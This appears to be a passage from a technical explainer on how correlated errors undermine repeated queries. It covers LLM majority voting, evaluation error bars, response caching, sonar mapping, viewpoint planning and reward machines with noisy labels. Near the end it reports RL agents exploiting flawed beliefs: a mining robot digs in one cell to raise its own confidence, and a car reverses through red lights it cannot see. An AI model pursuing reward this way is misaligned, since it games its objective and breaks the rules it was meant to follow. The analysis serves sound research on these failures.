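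The reverse can also happen, as when voting put the less accurate Phi ahead of Llama in the earlier example. On QNLI, Phi at temperature 2.0 had a ρ of 0.52 and gained about 2 points from five votes, while Llama at 0.2 had a ρ of 0.88 and gained almost nothing. Phi was already 0.37 points ahead at three votes. The two-query bounds for these settings overlap, so they would have shown that the reversal was possible, but not that it would happen.

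A small test leaves even more open. On 496 school mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-14B got both answers right on 441, split on 23 and got both wrong on 32. The bounds for nine votes ran from 85% to 97%, which says nothing about whether voting helps. Nine queries per problem eventually showed a rise from 91.9% to 92.7%. (Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers. When wrong votes scatter, the most popular answer can be right without a majority, so the lower bound still holds but the upper one doesn't.)

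Newer models look more like Qwen2.5 than like Phi. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the same label in all twelve varied requests for 28 of 30 items, and six of those 28 labels were wrong. They tested voting with four other models. Taking three votes changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.4 points with identical requests and by +0.2 to +1.1 points with varied ones, all within sampling error. On 93 further contracts, three of the four models did slightly worse with voting. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which language models stand in for individual voters, reports that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and that using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group.

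### A million steps without an error

Repetition can work very well when the errors are transient. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs move one at a time between three pegs and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move in a separate call that contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

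The arithmetic explains why three votes' lead is enough. If an item's answers are right with probability q, and all wrong answers coincide, the wrong answer is first to lead by k votes with probability

1 ÷ [1 + (q/(1 − q))ᵏ]

With single queries, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand wrong moves. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move drops to about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand over the entire puzzle. But this requires q to be high on every move. A single position where the model prefers the wrong move would probably ruin the run, so the worst item matters here, and an average such as ρ can look excellent even when that item is bad.

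Before the million-move run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves. No move was wrong both times, as independence predicts. This justified attempting the full run, which was the real test, but it is fairly weak evidence. If the model were persistently wrong on three in every 10,000 moves, a sample of this size would still miss all such moves about 5% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 300 of them.

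If errors in that run had been independent, at most one or two moves should have had both of their first two votes wrong. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers beyond about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, typically because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the double errors.

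One move still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong answers the model read one peg from the wrong end, taking disc 14 for the top disc when it was disc 2. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers and their votes were not added together. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing as more samples were drawn afterwards.

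This task was favourable to resampling. The model was given the strategy, and its mistakes were mostly slips in applying a clear rule, which a fresh attempt tends not to repeat. Qwen's errors on QNLI, by contrast, were misjudgments that it repeated nearly every time. Meyerson and colleagues found no explanation for the much higher error rates on a few moves. They suggest rewording the prompt where resampling isn't enough, but Phi's results are a reason to test rewording before relying on it.

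### Counting queries as if they were items

The effective number of queries limits what a designer can learn from a test, as well as what an agent can learn in use. If a designer queries twenty photographs a hundred times each and treats the 2,000 answers as independent, the estimate of the doorway classifier's accuracy appears to have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, when the true figure is 5.1.

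The standard fix is to treat all answers about one item as a cluster when computing the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this method for groups of related questions. A cluster counts as one observation if its answers are perfectly correlated, and the usual formula applies if they are uncorrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test score into variance between questions and variance between a model's answers to the same question. For right-or-wrong scores, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. Rerunning a test on the same questions and reporting the spread of the scores captures only the variance between answers to the same question, so if ρ is 1, the spread is zero however few questions there are.

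Extra repeats are worthwhile in the common case where two models answer the same questions. Much of the difference between questions then cancels out, often leaving the randomness of individual answers. On a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that averaging repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

### Taking agreement for accuracy

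Running a classifier twice on each unlabelled input avoids the expense of labelling and shows how often its two answers differ. On a yes-or-no question, this rate limits how much a majority vote of three answers could change the results. A low enough rate therefore shows that voting is pointless, but no rate can show that voting helps, because two matching answers may both be right or both be wrong.

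Zhang and colleagues used their 93 additional contracts to check how often a model was right when all twelve of its answers agreed. The rate ranged from 80% to 92% across four models. Jev, a model with a multiple-choice interface, was unanimous most often, but its unanimous answers were right least often.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 random samples. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent as model size increased, while errors that varied between samples fell sharply. A detector that flags answers when samples disagree did well on the varying errors but scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is chance. The detector's result is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated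 errors for their lack of disagreement. The trend with size is more useful, because if improving a model mainly removes varying errors, ρ rises, and a ρ measured on last year's model will overstate how much repeated queries help with its successor.

### Hidden caching

The two-query bounds assume that each answer about an item is a separate draw with the same q. This seems to hold when the tester controls the sampling. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives each possible answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in runs where the most popular answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions but only 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 answers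 came from someone else's pipeline with unrecorded settings, so it is unclear whether the model or the pipeline caused the shortfall.

Software between the agent and the model can break the assumption that repeated queries give independent answers. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for running language models, uses a random seed of 0 unless the user changes it, so a second run reproduces the first even at temperatures above zero. The serving system in *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) computes the seed from the prompt and stores recent responses. Identical prompts then get identical answers at any temperature, so retries cost less but provide no new evidence.

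A cache that operates only during the test makes ρ appear to be 1, so the designer gives up on repeated queries that might have helped. It is more dangerous to test with fresh answers and deploy with cached ones, because the agent then counts copies as new evidence. Liu simulated a cache on 128 problems by serving every answer three times. The first two answers always agreed, so the bounds narrowed to a single value, and the accuracy of larger votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points.

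*One Token Is Enough* (2026) treats a lack of variation at temperature 1, combined with unusually fast responses, as a sign of cached answers. It found no clear instance among 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same answer, so most such unanimity is genuine. Ordinary prompt caching doesn't cause repeated answers, because it stores the server's processing of the prompt and the model still generates a new answer. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) presents a tool that lets programmers declare which calls may reuse an answer and which need a fresh one. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, keeps a separate cache for each pass through the test items, though users can switch this off.

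### An agent that meets different items

Both p and ρ describe a classifier on a particular mix of items. Suppose the doorway robot moves to a building with many glass doors, where 30% of photographs are persistently misleading instead of 6%. Three-vote accuracy drops from 93.5% to 69.6%, and no analysis of the original 1,000 photographs would have predicted the drop.

Real classifiers have such weak spots. Jev had 17 persistent errors on the 93 contracts, and 13 of them fell on the 42 items where the contract didn't mention the subject, a rate of 31% compared with 8% on the other items. A law firm whose contracts often don't mention the subject would therefore see a much higher rate of repeated errors than the overall average. Gains from voting can be just as uneven. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on 198 hard science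 problems from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered it on 57% of the individual problems. The average rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses, so an agent that mostly meets the kind of problem where voting lowers accuracy would do better to ask once.

The agent's behaviour also changes the mix of items it queries. A robot that stops and looks again whenever it is unsure will take more photographs of confusing doorways than of easy ones, while a test set contains two queries for each doorway. The designer should therefore sample test items from the agent's logs, in the proportions in which the agent met them, and draw a new sample whenever the policy changes.

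## Updating a belief about one fact and choosing where to look next

A robot takes readings as it drives, and it has to decide how much each one should change its belief and where to take the next. Both decisions depend on which readings are likely to share an error. Roboticists ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they began to build maps with sonar.

### Sonar maps and redundant readings

A sonar sensor measures the distance to an object by timing the echo of a sound pulse. The beam is wide and the echoes are unreliable, so geometry alone can't turn a few readings into a map. *Occupancy Grids*, a 1990 paper, describes what became the standard solution. The robot divides its floor plan into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Each reading lowers the odds for cells the pulse seems to have crossed and raises them for cells near the measured distance. Whether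 a wall fills a cell doesn't change, so the robot can multiply the cell's odds by a factor for each new reading.

Smooth walls reflect sound much as mirrors reflect light. A sonar pulse that meets one at an angle glances off and may return only after hitting several other surfaces, so the measured distance is too long. *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids* reports that most of the sonar readings in one narrow, smooth-walled corridor were wrong in this way. A parked robot keeps sending the same pulse at the same angle, so the error persists.

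Suppose each false reading multiplies the odds that a wall cell is empty by 1.5. One such reading moves the probability from 50% to 60%. Twenty of them multiply the odds by about 3,300, and the map then gives a 99.97% probability that the wall isn't there. At two pulses a second, a robot standing still collects twenty readings in ten seconds. It then takes twenty correct readings of the same strength to bring the cell back to 50%.

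Part of the trouble is that a grid stores one number per cell and no record of the readings behind it, as the 1997 paper *Bayes Networks for Sonar Sensor Fusion* points out. A repeated reading then has the same effect as a new one. Kurt Konolige's mapping method, also from 1997, adds such a record. As Collins, Collins and Ryan (2007) describe it in *Improved Occupancy Grid Learning*, each cell has a set of "pose buckets", which list the distances and angles from which readings have already affected it. The robot updates the cell with the first reading from a given distance and angle and discards any later ones.

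Collins and colleagues scored 36 maps from two real and two simulated environments. Their score combines a map's resemblance to the ideal map with how often a robot using it would plan an impossible path or miss a possible one. Konolige's method scored 0.76 and the original grid method, by Moravec and Elfes, scored 0.67. The difference can't be attributed to the buckets alone, because Konolige's method also tries to handle mirror-like reflections. A slower method by Sebastian Thrun, which waits for all the data and then searches for the map that best explains it, scored 0.84. Collins and colleagues' own method, which keeps the buckets but first filters out suspicious readings, scored 0.87. The filter matters because a bucket keeps the first reading that arrives, so a false one shuts out the correct ones that follow.

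Bucketing also treats readings in neighbouring buckets as independent, even when they share an error. If the buckets are 10 cm wide, a robot that moves one metre towards a glare-covered door can count the same mistake ten times as independent evidence. If they are three metres wide, the robot would discard views that might have corrected the mistake.

### Rules for counting repeated answers

We can compare the options using the doorway classifier that is always wrong on 6% of photographs and wrong 10% of the time overall. Suppose the robot starts from even odds, stays where it is, and asks about one photograph repeatedly, getting "clear" every time. How strongly it then believes the doorway is clear depends on the rule it uses to update its belief.

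| Rule | After 5 "clear" answers | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer in full | 99.998% | practically 100% |
| Count only the first answer | 90% | 90% |
| Give every answer a fixed weight of 0.3 | 96.4% | 99.9998% |
| Reduce the weights as answers accumulate | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Model the misleading photographs | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The last row is correct for this classifier. The errors in the other rows do different kinds of damage.

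If the robot only has to pick the more likely state, counting every answer in full leads to the same choice as a majority vote, and with three answers no other rule could do better. However, counting this way makes the robot overconfident. If it waits for 99% certainty before driving through, three "clear" answers are enough for it to go, but the doorway will be blocked in 6.8% of such cases.

Counting only the first answer avoids this but discards the information in later answers, so the whole gain from voting is lost. It also means the robot can never reach 99% without moving, which may be what the designer wants.

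A compromise is to raise each likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1, so that a "clear" multiplies the odds by 9ʷ instead of 9. A fixed w only delays false certainty, as the 0.3 row shows. Setting w to 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] limits belief by making the total weight of n answers equal to the effective number of queries. For this classifier, the limit is 97.9%, which is still too high for unanimous answers. The method also gives mixed answers too little weight. Four "clear" answers and one "blocked" give 88%, but the correct figure is 99.99% because the disagreement rules out a persistently misleading photograph.

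Modelling the dependence gives the right answer in both cases, but only if the model is accurate. If the classifier has many easy photographs, the fall to 86.8% is unjustified, and the robot will turn away from doorways it could safely use.

### Skipping similar frames

A robot with a video camera or laser scanner can apply Konolige's idea to views instead of positions. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (Li and Guivant, 2020) does this for a laser scanner on a car. A tracker follows each object from scan to scan, and a neural network classifies the object only when its appearance has changed enough. Each classification counts in full, and the scans in between leave the belief unchanged. Li and Guivant warn that adjacent scans usually look alike and get similar answers, so counting them all would make the result overconfident.

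They tested this on recordings from the KITTI driving dataset, stopping the network's training early to leave room for improvement. The score for pedestrians, which rises when a detector finds more of them with fewer false alarms, went from 54.4% to 79.3% when the tracker had perfect information about which object was which. With a real tracker, it went from 57.5% to 73.0%. Both comparisons used classification of single scans as the baseline, so most of the gain may come from combining scans rather than from skipping similar ones. A test of how much two scans must differ for the second to be used gives better evidence for skipping. The best threshold was a 16% change in the number of laser points for pedestrians and 22% for cyclists, whereas a threshold near zero would have admitted almost every scan. For cars, the threshold made little difference.

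The number of points is a crude measure of whether a view is new. A cyclist riding straight towards the scanner returns more and more points while showing the same side, and one who turns at a constant distance may show a new side without changing the count. Li and Guivant also stop updating an object's label once the tracker's confidence is high enough, which saves a lot of computation but prevents later views from correcting a confident mistake.

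### Evidence that arrives by two routes

An agent can count the same evidence twice even if the classifier is queried only once. Suppose one robot photographs the doorway, puts the odds that it is clear at 9 to 1, and radios this to a second robot that has seen nothing. The second robot adopts the same odds and later sends them back. If the first robot treats the message as new evidence, it multiplies 9 by 9 and gets odds of 81 to 1, even though both estimates come from the same photograph.

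The same thing can happen inside a single robot. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes AICON, a control method in which separate estimators track quantities such as the positions of the robot's hand, a cube and a drawer. The estimators correct one another through known relationships, for instance that a grasped cube moves with the hand. If these links form a loop, information from one sensor can reach an estimator along two paths, and the estimator will treat the two arrivals as independent. Its uncertainty then shrinks faster than the evidence justifies. Because an AICON robot also uses these uncertainties to choose its actions, the error affects its behavior too. Links that don't form a loop don't cause this problem.

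Mengers and colleagues suggest a cautious remedy called covariance intersection. It applies to numerical estimates with known variances. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to add their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances, v is the variance of the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Two estimates of the distance to a wall, each with a standard error of 2 cm, have a combined standard error of 1.4 cm if they are independent. If both come from the same reading, the standard error should stay at 2 cm. Covariance intersection gives 2 cm in both cases, so it is right in the second and discards real information in the first.

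The method is more useful when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose one estimate of a cube's position has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another has the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. Adding the precisions would give 0.9, which is correct only if the estimates are independent. The same principle works for yes-or-no beliefs if the weights on the two sets of odds sum to 1. The first robot would then combine its own odds of 9 to 1 with the returned odds of 9 to 1 and stay at 9 to 1.

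If neither input overstates its certainty, covariance intersection won't overstate it either, however the two errors are correlated. It therefore prevents double counting but can't correct for a sensor whose stated error rate is too low. Mengers and colleagues leave the designer to decide where in the network to apply it, so the designer has to find the loops first.

### Readings that become independent with distance

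The rules above treat a reading as a repeat or as new, or give all readings the same weight. A moving robot needs a model that can treat a reading as partly new, because two photographs taken a metre apart share some causes of error but not others. Velez and colleagues built such a model for their robot, which looks for doors and signs.

In place of the surroundings, the hidden common cause of the detector's errors, they put a simpler story. With probability α, a new reading is independent of the earlier ones and counts in full. With probability 1 − α, it depends on them. In the simpler of their two versions, a dependent reading just copies the nearest earlier one and adds nothing, so that

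new belief = α × (belief if the reading is independent) + (1 − α) × (old belief)

α is the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint divided by three metres, capped at 1. A second photograph from the same spot therefore has no effect, and one from three metres or more away counts in full.

Suppose the doorway robot is 90% confident that the doorway is clear after one "clear" answer, then drives one metre and gets a second "clear". An independent answer would raise its confidence to 98.8%. With α at one third, the new belief is ⅓ × 0.988 + ⅔ × 0.90, or 92.9%. The probability that the doorway is blocked falls by less than a third, whereas an agent that assumes independence would reduce it by almost nine tenths.

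This averaging is a shortcut, and it works less well when answers disagree. If a dependent answer is always a copy, a second answer of "blocked" can't be dependent, because it differs from the first. Bayes' rule would count it in full and return the robot's belief to 50%. The formula still gives it a weight of one third, which leaves the belief at 77%. When the answers agree, the shortcut is harmless because it gives 92.9%, close to the 92.6% from Bayes' rule.

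Measuring only to the nearest earlier viewpoint can also leave the robot less confident when it takes more photographs, even if they all agree. If the robot drives three metres and then takes its second photograph, another "clear" raises its confidence to 98.8%. If it also stops for photographs at one and two metres, and all of them come back "clear", its confidence reaches only 96.5%, because each new viewpoint is just a metre from the last. Velez and colleagues call this version very coarse.

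Their other version learns from data how quickly readings become independent. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value at a new point from values at nearby points and attaches a variance to the prediction. For each object, the robot predicts the detector's next output from the readings it has already taken of that object. If σ² is the variance of this prediction, then

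α = 1 − e^(−γσ²)

where γ is a constant fitted to training data. At a viewpoint the robot has already used, the prediction is certain, so σ² and α are both zero and the reading adds nothing. Further away σ² grows and α rises towards 1. (The sentence that accompanies this formula in the paper has the two limits reversed, which matters to anyone who implements it.)

The fitted constants don't always behave this way. For signs, α can be very close to 1. For real doors, the published values keep σ² at or below 0.002, which limits α to about 1% at any distance, so the robot could never treat two looks at a real door as close to independent. Velez and colleagues used the simpler version for all their door experiments.

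Both versions assume that moving away removes an error. This is reasonable for glare, but a realistic photograph of a door on a wall may cause an error from every position. Even then, under the distance model, each further "clear" from a metre away removes about 30% of the remaining doubt, so enough of them will bring the robot arbitrarily close to certainty. A designer who expects such errors needs to add a probability that the object itself is misleading, as in the model of the 6% of photographs.

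### Choosing a viewpoint

An agent's assumptions about the dependence between errors also determine where it takes its next reading. Suppose the robot is 90% sure the doorway is clear. It loses 100 points for hitting an obstacle, 5 for a detour, 1 for a photograph and 1 for driving three metres to a new viewpoint. Driving through now would lose 10 points on average, so the detour is better, but taking another photograph first might be better still.

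A robot that assumes independence gives a second "clear" an 82% chance and a "blocked" an 18% chance. It would drive through after "clear" and take the detour after "blocked", for an average loss of 1.9 points before counting the photograph. With the photograph included, it expects to lose 2.9 points if it stays where it is and 3.9 if it moves three metres, so it stays. If the classifier is a fixed program and the scene hasn't changed, the second answer is certain to be "clear", and the robot drives through with the same 10% risk as before. Its true average loss is 11 points, more than twice the loss from the detour it would have taken without the second photograph.

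A robot with the distance model would move three metres and lose 3.9 points on average. It would also calculate that moving one metre isn't enough, because a second "clear" from there would raise its confidence to only 93%. The detour is still the better choice at that level, so the photograph couldn't change what the robot does.

Velez and colleagues' planner makes this kind of comparison over whole routes. When the detector reports a possible door, the robot estimates how much a reading from each surrounding position would reduce its uncertainty. The most informative positions for doors are eight to ten metres directly in front of them. The planner samples routes that favour such positions and picks the one with the lowest total of travel cost and expected cost of mistakes. After each reading, the estimates drop for nearby positions, so the robot favours places it hasn't used. With the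 Gaussian process version, the planner can calculate this drop before taking a reading, because σ² depends only on where the readings are taken. The disadvantage is that α doesn't change with the detector's answers. Even if readings from one spot disagree, which suggests that the detector's errors there are transient, the robot gives further readings from that spot no more weight.

Planning viewpoints can also help an agent that assumes independence. *Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection* (Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues, 2013) simulated a camera that moves around a table to identify a bottle and its orientation. A wrong decision added 75 penalty points, and each view added 1 point plus the distance moved. The paper's planner, which looks several views ahead, averaged 15.91 points in total. The average was 19.29 for a planner that picked the most informative next view relative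 to the distance, 24.82 for random movement, and 31.52 for deciding from a single view.

Two features of this study limit the harm from assuming independence. Atanasov and colleagues account for which parts of the object are hidden, so they model one shared cause of error directly. The penalty for each view also stops the camera from taking endless readings from one place. But the planner still counts a repeated view as new evidence, and looking again without moving carries the smallest penalty of any view. The two simpler movement strategies could not return to a viewpoint, and the same restriction would have been easy to apply to the main planner.

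### Trials on doors and signs

In simulation, Velez and colleagues compared their planner with RTBSS, an existing POMDP planner that treats all readings as independent. In the table below, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the robot reports. The door simulations used the distance model, and the sign simulations used the Gaussian process.

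| Simulation | Trials per planner | Precision: correlation model / independence | Recall: correlation model / independence | Path in metres: correlation model / independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door | 50 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 55.0 / 47.6 |
| Four doors | 50 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 138.2 / 160.7 |
| One sign | 20 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 20.4 / 18.4 |
| Two signs | 20 | 0.93 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 33.8 / 23.3 |

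The two-sign result fits the theory best. RTBSS overvalued readings taken close together, reached high confidence too soon and took a shorter path, while the planner with the correlation model spread its readings out and made far fewer mistakes. With one sign, the differences in precision and recall are smaller than the standard errors, so they show very little. With four doors, the planner with the correlation model found more of the real doors but also reported more false ones, and this time RTBSS travelled further.

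The planners also differed in which viewpoints they could choose. RTBSS was limited to a grid with 2.5-metre spacing, while the other planner could stop anywhere, and Velez and colleagues think this most likely explains its advantage with one door. The grid also made the independence assumption less harmful than usual. Under the distance model, readings from neighbouring grid points already have an α of 0.83, so in the door simulations RTBSS could make a serious error only by looking again from the same point.

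The simulation also favoured the correlation model. *Active Exploration for Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same system, explains that the simulator produced detections using the learned detector model and the same α. The planner's assumptions about how errors repeat were therefore true by construction in the simulation, but they may not be true in a real corridor.

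Velez and colleagues also ran trials on a robotic wheelchair in an office, but did not include RTBSS. They compared their planner with a greedy strategy that kept visiting the most informative viewpoint, whatever the distance, until its belief passed a threshold. In ten trials of each method on doors, the planner's precision was 0.70 and the greedy strategy's was 0.53, a difference well within the margin of error. The planner's average path was 92 metres, compared with 154 for the greedy strategy. On signs, the greedy strategy made no mistakes in five trials but travelled 103 metres on average, while the planner travelled 35 metres with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.80. Three trials in another building showed a similar pattern. Overall, the planner gave up some accuracy for shorter paths, but how much the correlation model contributed to this is unknown.

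The detectors in these experiments were also slow. The door detector took about 4.5 seconds per image, so a robot moving at one metre per second would have covered 4.5 metres between readings, more than the distance at which the model treats readings as fully independent. A detector that processes 30 images a second gives the same robot 30 readings per metre, nearly all of them redundant. Independence is therefore a worse assumption for a fast modern detector than for the one Velez and colleagues used. The most informative experiment would be to run one planner with a fast detector on a real robot, using the learned α in half the trials and α fixed at 1 in the rest.

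## Tracking whether an event has happened

The doorway stays clear or blocked while the robot asks about it, so a "blocked" can offset an earlier "clear". When an agent tracks whether an event has happened at least once, the answer can change from no to yes at any step, and after that it stays yes. If the event has probability h at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it has happened within k steps is

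1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

For any h above zero, this climbs towards 100%. At 1% per step it reaches 63% after 100 steps and 95% after 300.

For an agent that concludes the event has happened after a single "yes", this formula gives the chance of a false conclusion, with a as the classifier's false positive rate. If a is 1% and errors are independent, then in 63% of runs where nothing happens, the agent will conclude within 100 queries that the event occurred. Persistent errors do this agent less harm, because if all 100 answers are copies of the first, the chance of a false conclusion stays at 1%.

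An agent that adds up probabilities has the opposite problem. The formula is right when each step is a separate chance for the event to happen, but its result is far too high when the agent counts one chance many times. If nobody knows how the steps are linked, the separate probabilities only show that the chance of at least one event lies between the largest of them and their sum. For ten steps at 10% each, that range is 10% to 100%, and assuming independence gives 65%.

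### Reward machines

Studying this problem requires a precise way to write down tasks that depend on the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used one. A reward machine is a small diagram of task states joined by arrows, where each arrow has a condition and a reward. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot reaches the coffee machine. From there, reaching the office earns one point and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task without a reward.

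The machine's input at each step is the set of events that just occurred, such as "at the coffee machine", rather than camera images or grid positions. A labelling function produces this set from the robot's step, and the machine follows the matching arrow. The robot needs both the machine's state and its own position to choose its next move, because the right move at the office door depends on whether it is carrying coffee.

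With a perfect labelling function, the task state is always known. A real robot uses a classifier instead, and a single false "at the coffee machine" label changes the tracked state to "has coffee". No transition leads back, so the error lasts until the end of the task.

### Three ways to track the task state

Li and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to follow a reward machine when its labels come from a classifier.

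In the first method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, the agent treats the classifier's most likely answer at each step as true and moves the machine accordingly.

In the second, which they call Independent Belief Updating, the agent keeps a probability for every task state. Write σ for a possible set of events at the current step, u′ for the previous task state and u for the new one. Then

new belief in u = Σ (old belief in u′) × (probability the classifier gives to σ)

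where the sum covers every combination of u′ and σ for which the machine moves from u′ to u. The classifier's probability enters at full strength at each step, whatever happened at the steps before.

The third method, Temporal Dependency Modelling, uses a model that takes the whole history of observations and actions and outputs a probability for each task state, without using individual labels. The model is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Li and colleagues train it on past episodes for which they know the true task state.

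They also prove that the choice of classifier does not change the best policy. The agent faces a POMDP whose hidden state combines the states of the world and the machine, and the classifier's outputs depend only on history the agent already has. An agent that could learn perfectly from raw history could therefore ignore the classifier. In practice, a classifier makes the task much easier to learn, though a misleading belief can make it harder.

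### Design and results

Li and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated tasks. In gold mining, a robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. In traffic light, a car has to drive through an intersection, collect a package and return home. In kitchen, a robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. In colour matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour and has to touch the pillar of that colour before entering a portal.

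For gold mining, they wrote the classifier's probabilities by hand. For each of the other tasks, they collected 2,000 episodes from an agent acting at random, recorded the true events and task states, and trained neural networks on this data. The episodes contained 103,000 steps for traffic light, 397,000 for kitchen and 3.7 million for colour matching. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, using true rewards, with eight runs per method. For comparison, they included an agent with access to the true labels and another with a memory of past observations but no reward machine.

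The history model did about as well as the agent with true labels on every task. The memory-only agent made little progress on any. The results for the other two methods varied by task:

| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | History model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in a worthless cell and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
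| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Stays outside | Goes in and does the chores |
| Colour matching | Learns an effective policy | Learns an effective policy | Learns an effective policy |

### Digging in the same cell

The mining robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless lookalike. It has a fixed estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold. Suppose it digs repeatedly in a cell where that chance is 0.3. If it treats the digs as independent, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after the first dig. The second dig adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which raises the belief to 0.51. It reaches 0.66 after three digs and 0.97 after ten. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so every dig there has the same result and the true probability stays at 0.3.

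This gives the robot a reason to repeat an action that only raises its own belief. In this task, the robot loses 0.02 points per move, loses nothing by digging, and earns one point for delivering gold. Suppose it has dug once, and a second, unrelated cell with a 0.3 chance of gold lies five moves out of its way. Going there would lose the robot 0.1 points but raise the true chance of a successful delivery from 30% to 51%, for a net gain of 0.11. Under independent updating, the robot expects the same increase from digging again where it stands, without losing any points, so the detour never looks worthwhile.

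Using true rewards during training did not fix this, and neither did a record of which cells the robot had already dug in, which Li and colleagues gave to every method except the one with true labels. A likely reason is that the agent estimated the value of an action by averaging over task states, weighted by its belief in each. A higher belief that it had gold therefore automatically made a trip to the depot look better.

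An agent that trusts each label fails in a different way. The classifier gives one nearby pyrite cell a 60% chance of containing gold, and the agent treats this as certain. It digs there once and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier version of this work, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the classifier's errors on a similar mining task. Trusting each label worked well as long as every error was small enough to round away, but failed once the classifier's estimate for any cell was on the wrong side of 50%. Independent updating performed poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in one square. Trusting each label is cruder but more robust when errors are small, because rounding turns a 10% chance of gold into zero however often the robot digs, while independent updating turns it into 65% after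 ten digs.

### Staying out of the kitchen

The cleaning robot starts in the foyer, where it can't see the kitchen. Each of the three chores has a 1/3 chance of being done already. If queried from the foyer about whether the dishes are clean, an ideal classifier would correctly output a probability of 1/3 at every step. The error comes entirely from how independent updating combines these outputs. After t steps outside the kitchen, it gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of having been done at some point.

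After ten steps, the estimated probability that a chore is done is 98% for each chore, and the estimate for all three is 95%. The true probability that all three are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%, and it doesn't change while the robot waits, because nobody is cleaning.

This belief keeps the robot out of the kitchen because it makes leaving look more rewarding than going in to clean. The robot loses 0.05 points for opening the door and 0.05 for each chore, and it earns one point if the kitchen is clean when it leaves. If it goes straight in, it has two chores to do on average, so it loses about 0.15 in total and nets 0.85. After ten steps of wandering around the foyer, it estimates that leaving without going in is worth 0.95, but the true expected reward is 0.04.

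Here too, the robot failed even though it trained on true rewards. An agent that stays in the foyer rarely earns a reward, so it may have too little to learn from.

Trusting each label succeeds in the kitchen because of an error in the robot's belief. The method rounds each chore's one-in-three chance of being done down to "not done", which is wrong for one chore in three on average. This error sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. If each chore had a two-in-three chance of being done at the start, the same rounding would make the robot believe the kitchen was clean, and it would have no reason to look.

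### Reversing through a red light

The car's camera faces forwards, so it can't see the traffic light when the car reverses into the intersection. The light is red about 36% of the time. An agent that trusts each label treats this as "not red", so its tracked task state records no violation. It learned to drive through backwards, even when the light was red, because that was faster than waiting.

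The penalty for this comes late. In the 2022 version of the task, a car that has run a red light loses one point when it gets home, instead of gaining one, so a blind crossing loses 0.72 points on average. By the time the car gets home, its tracked state is the same whether or not it ran the light, so the agent has trouble connecting the penalty to the crossing.

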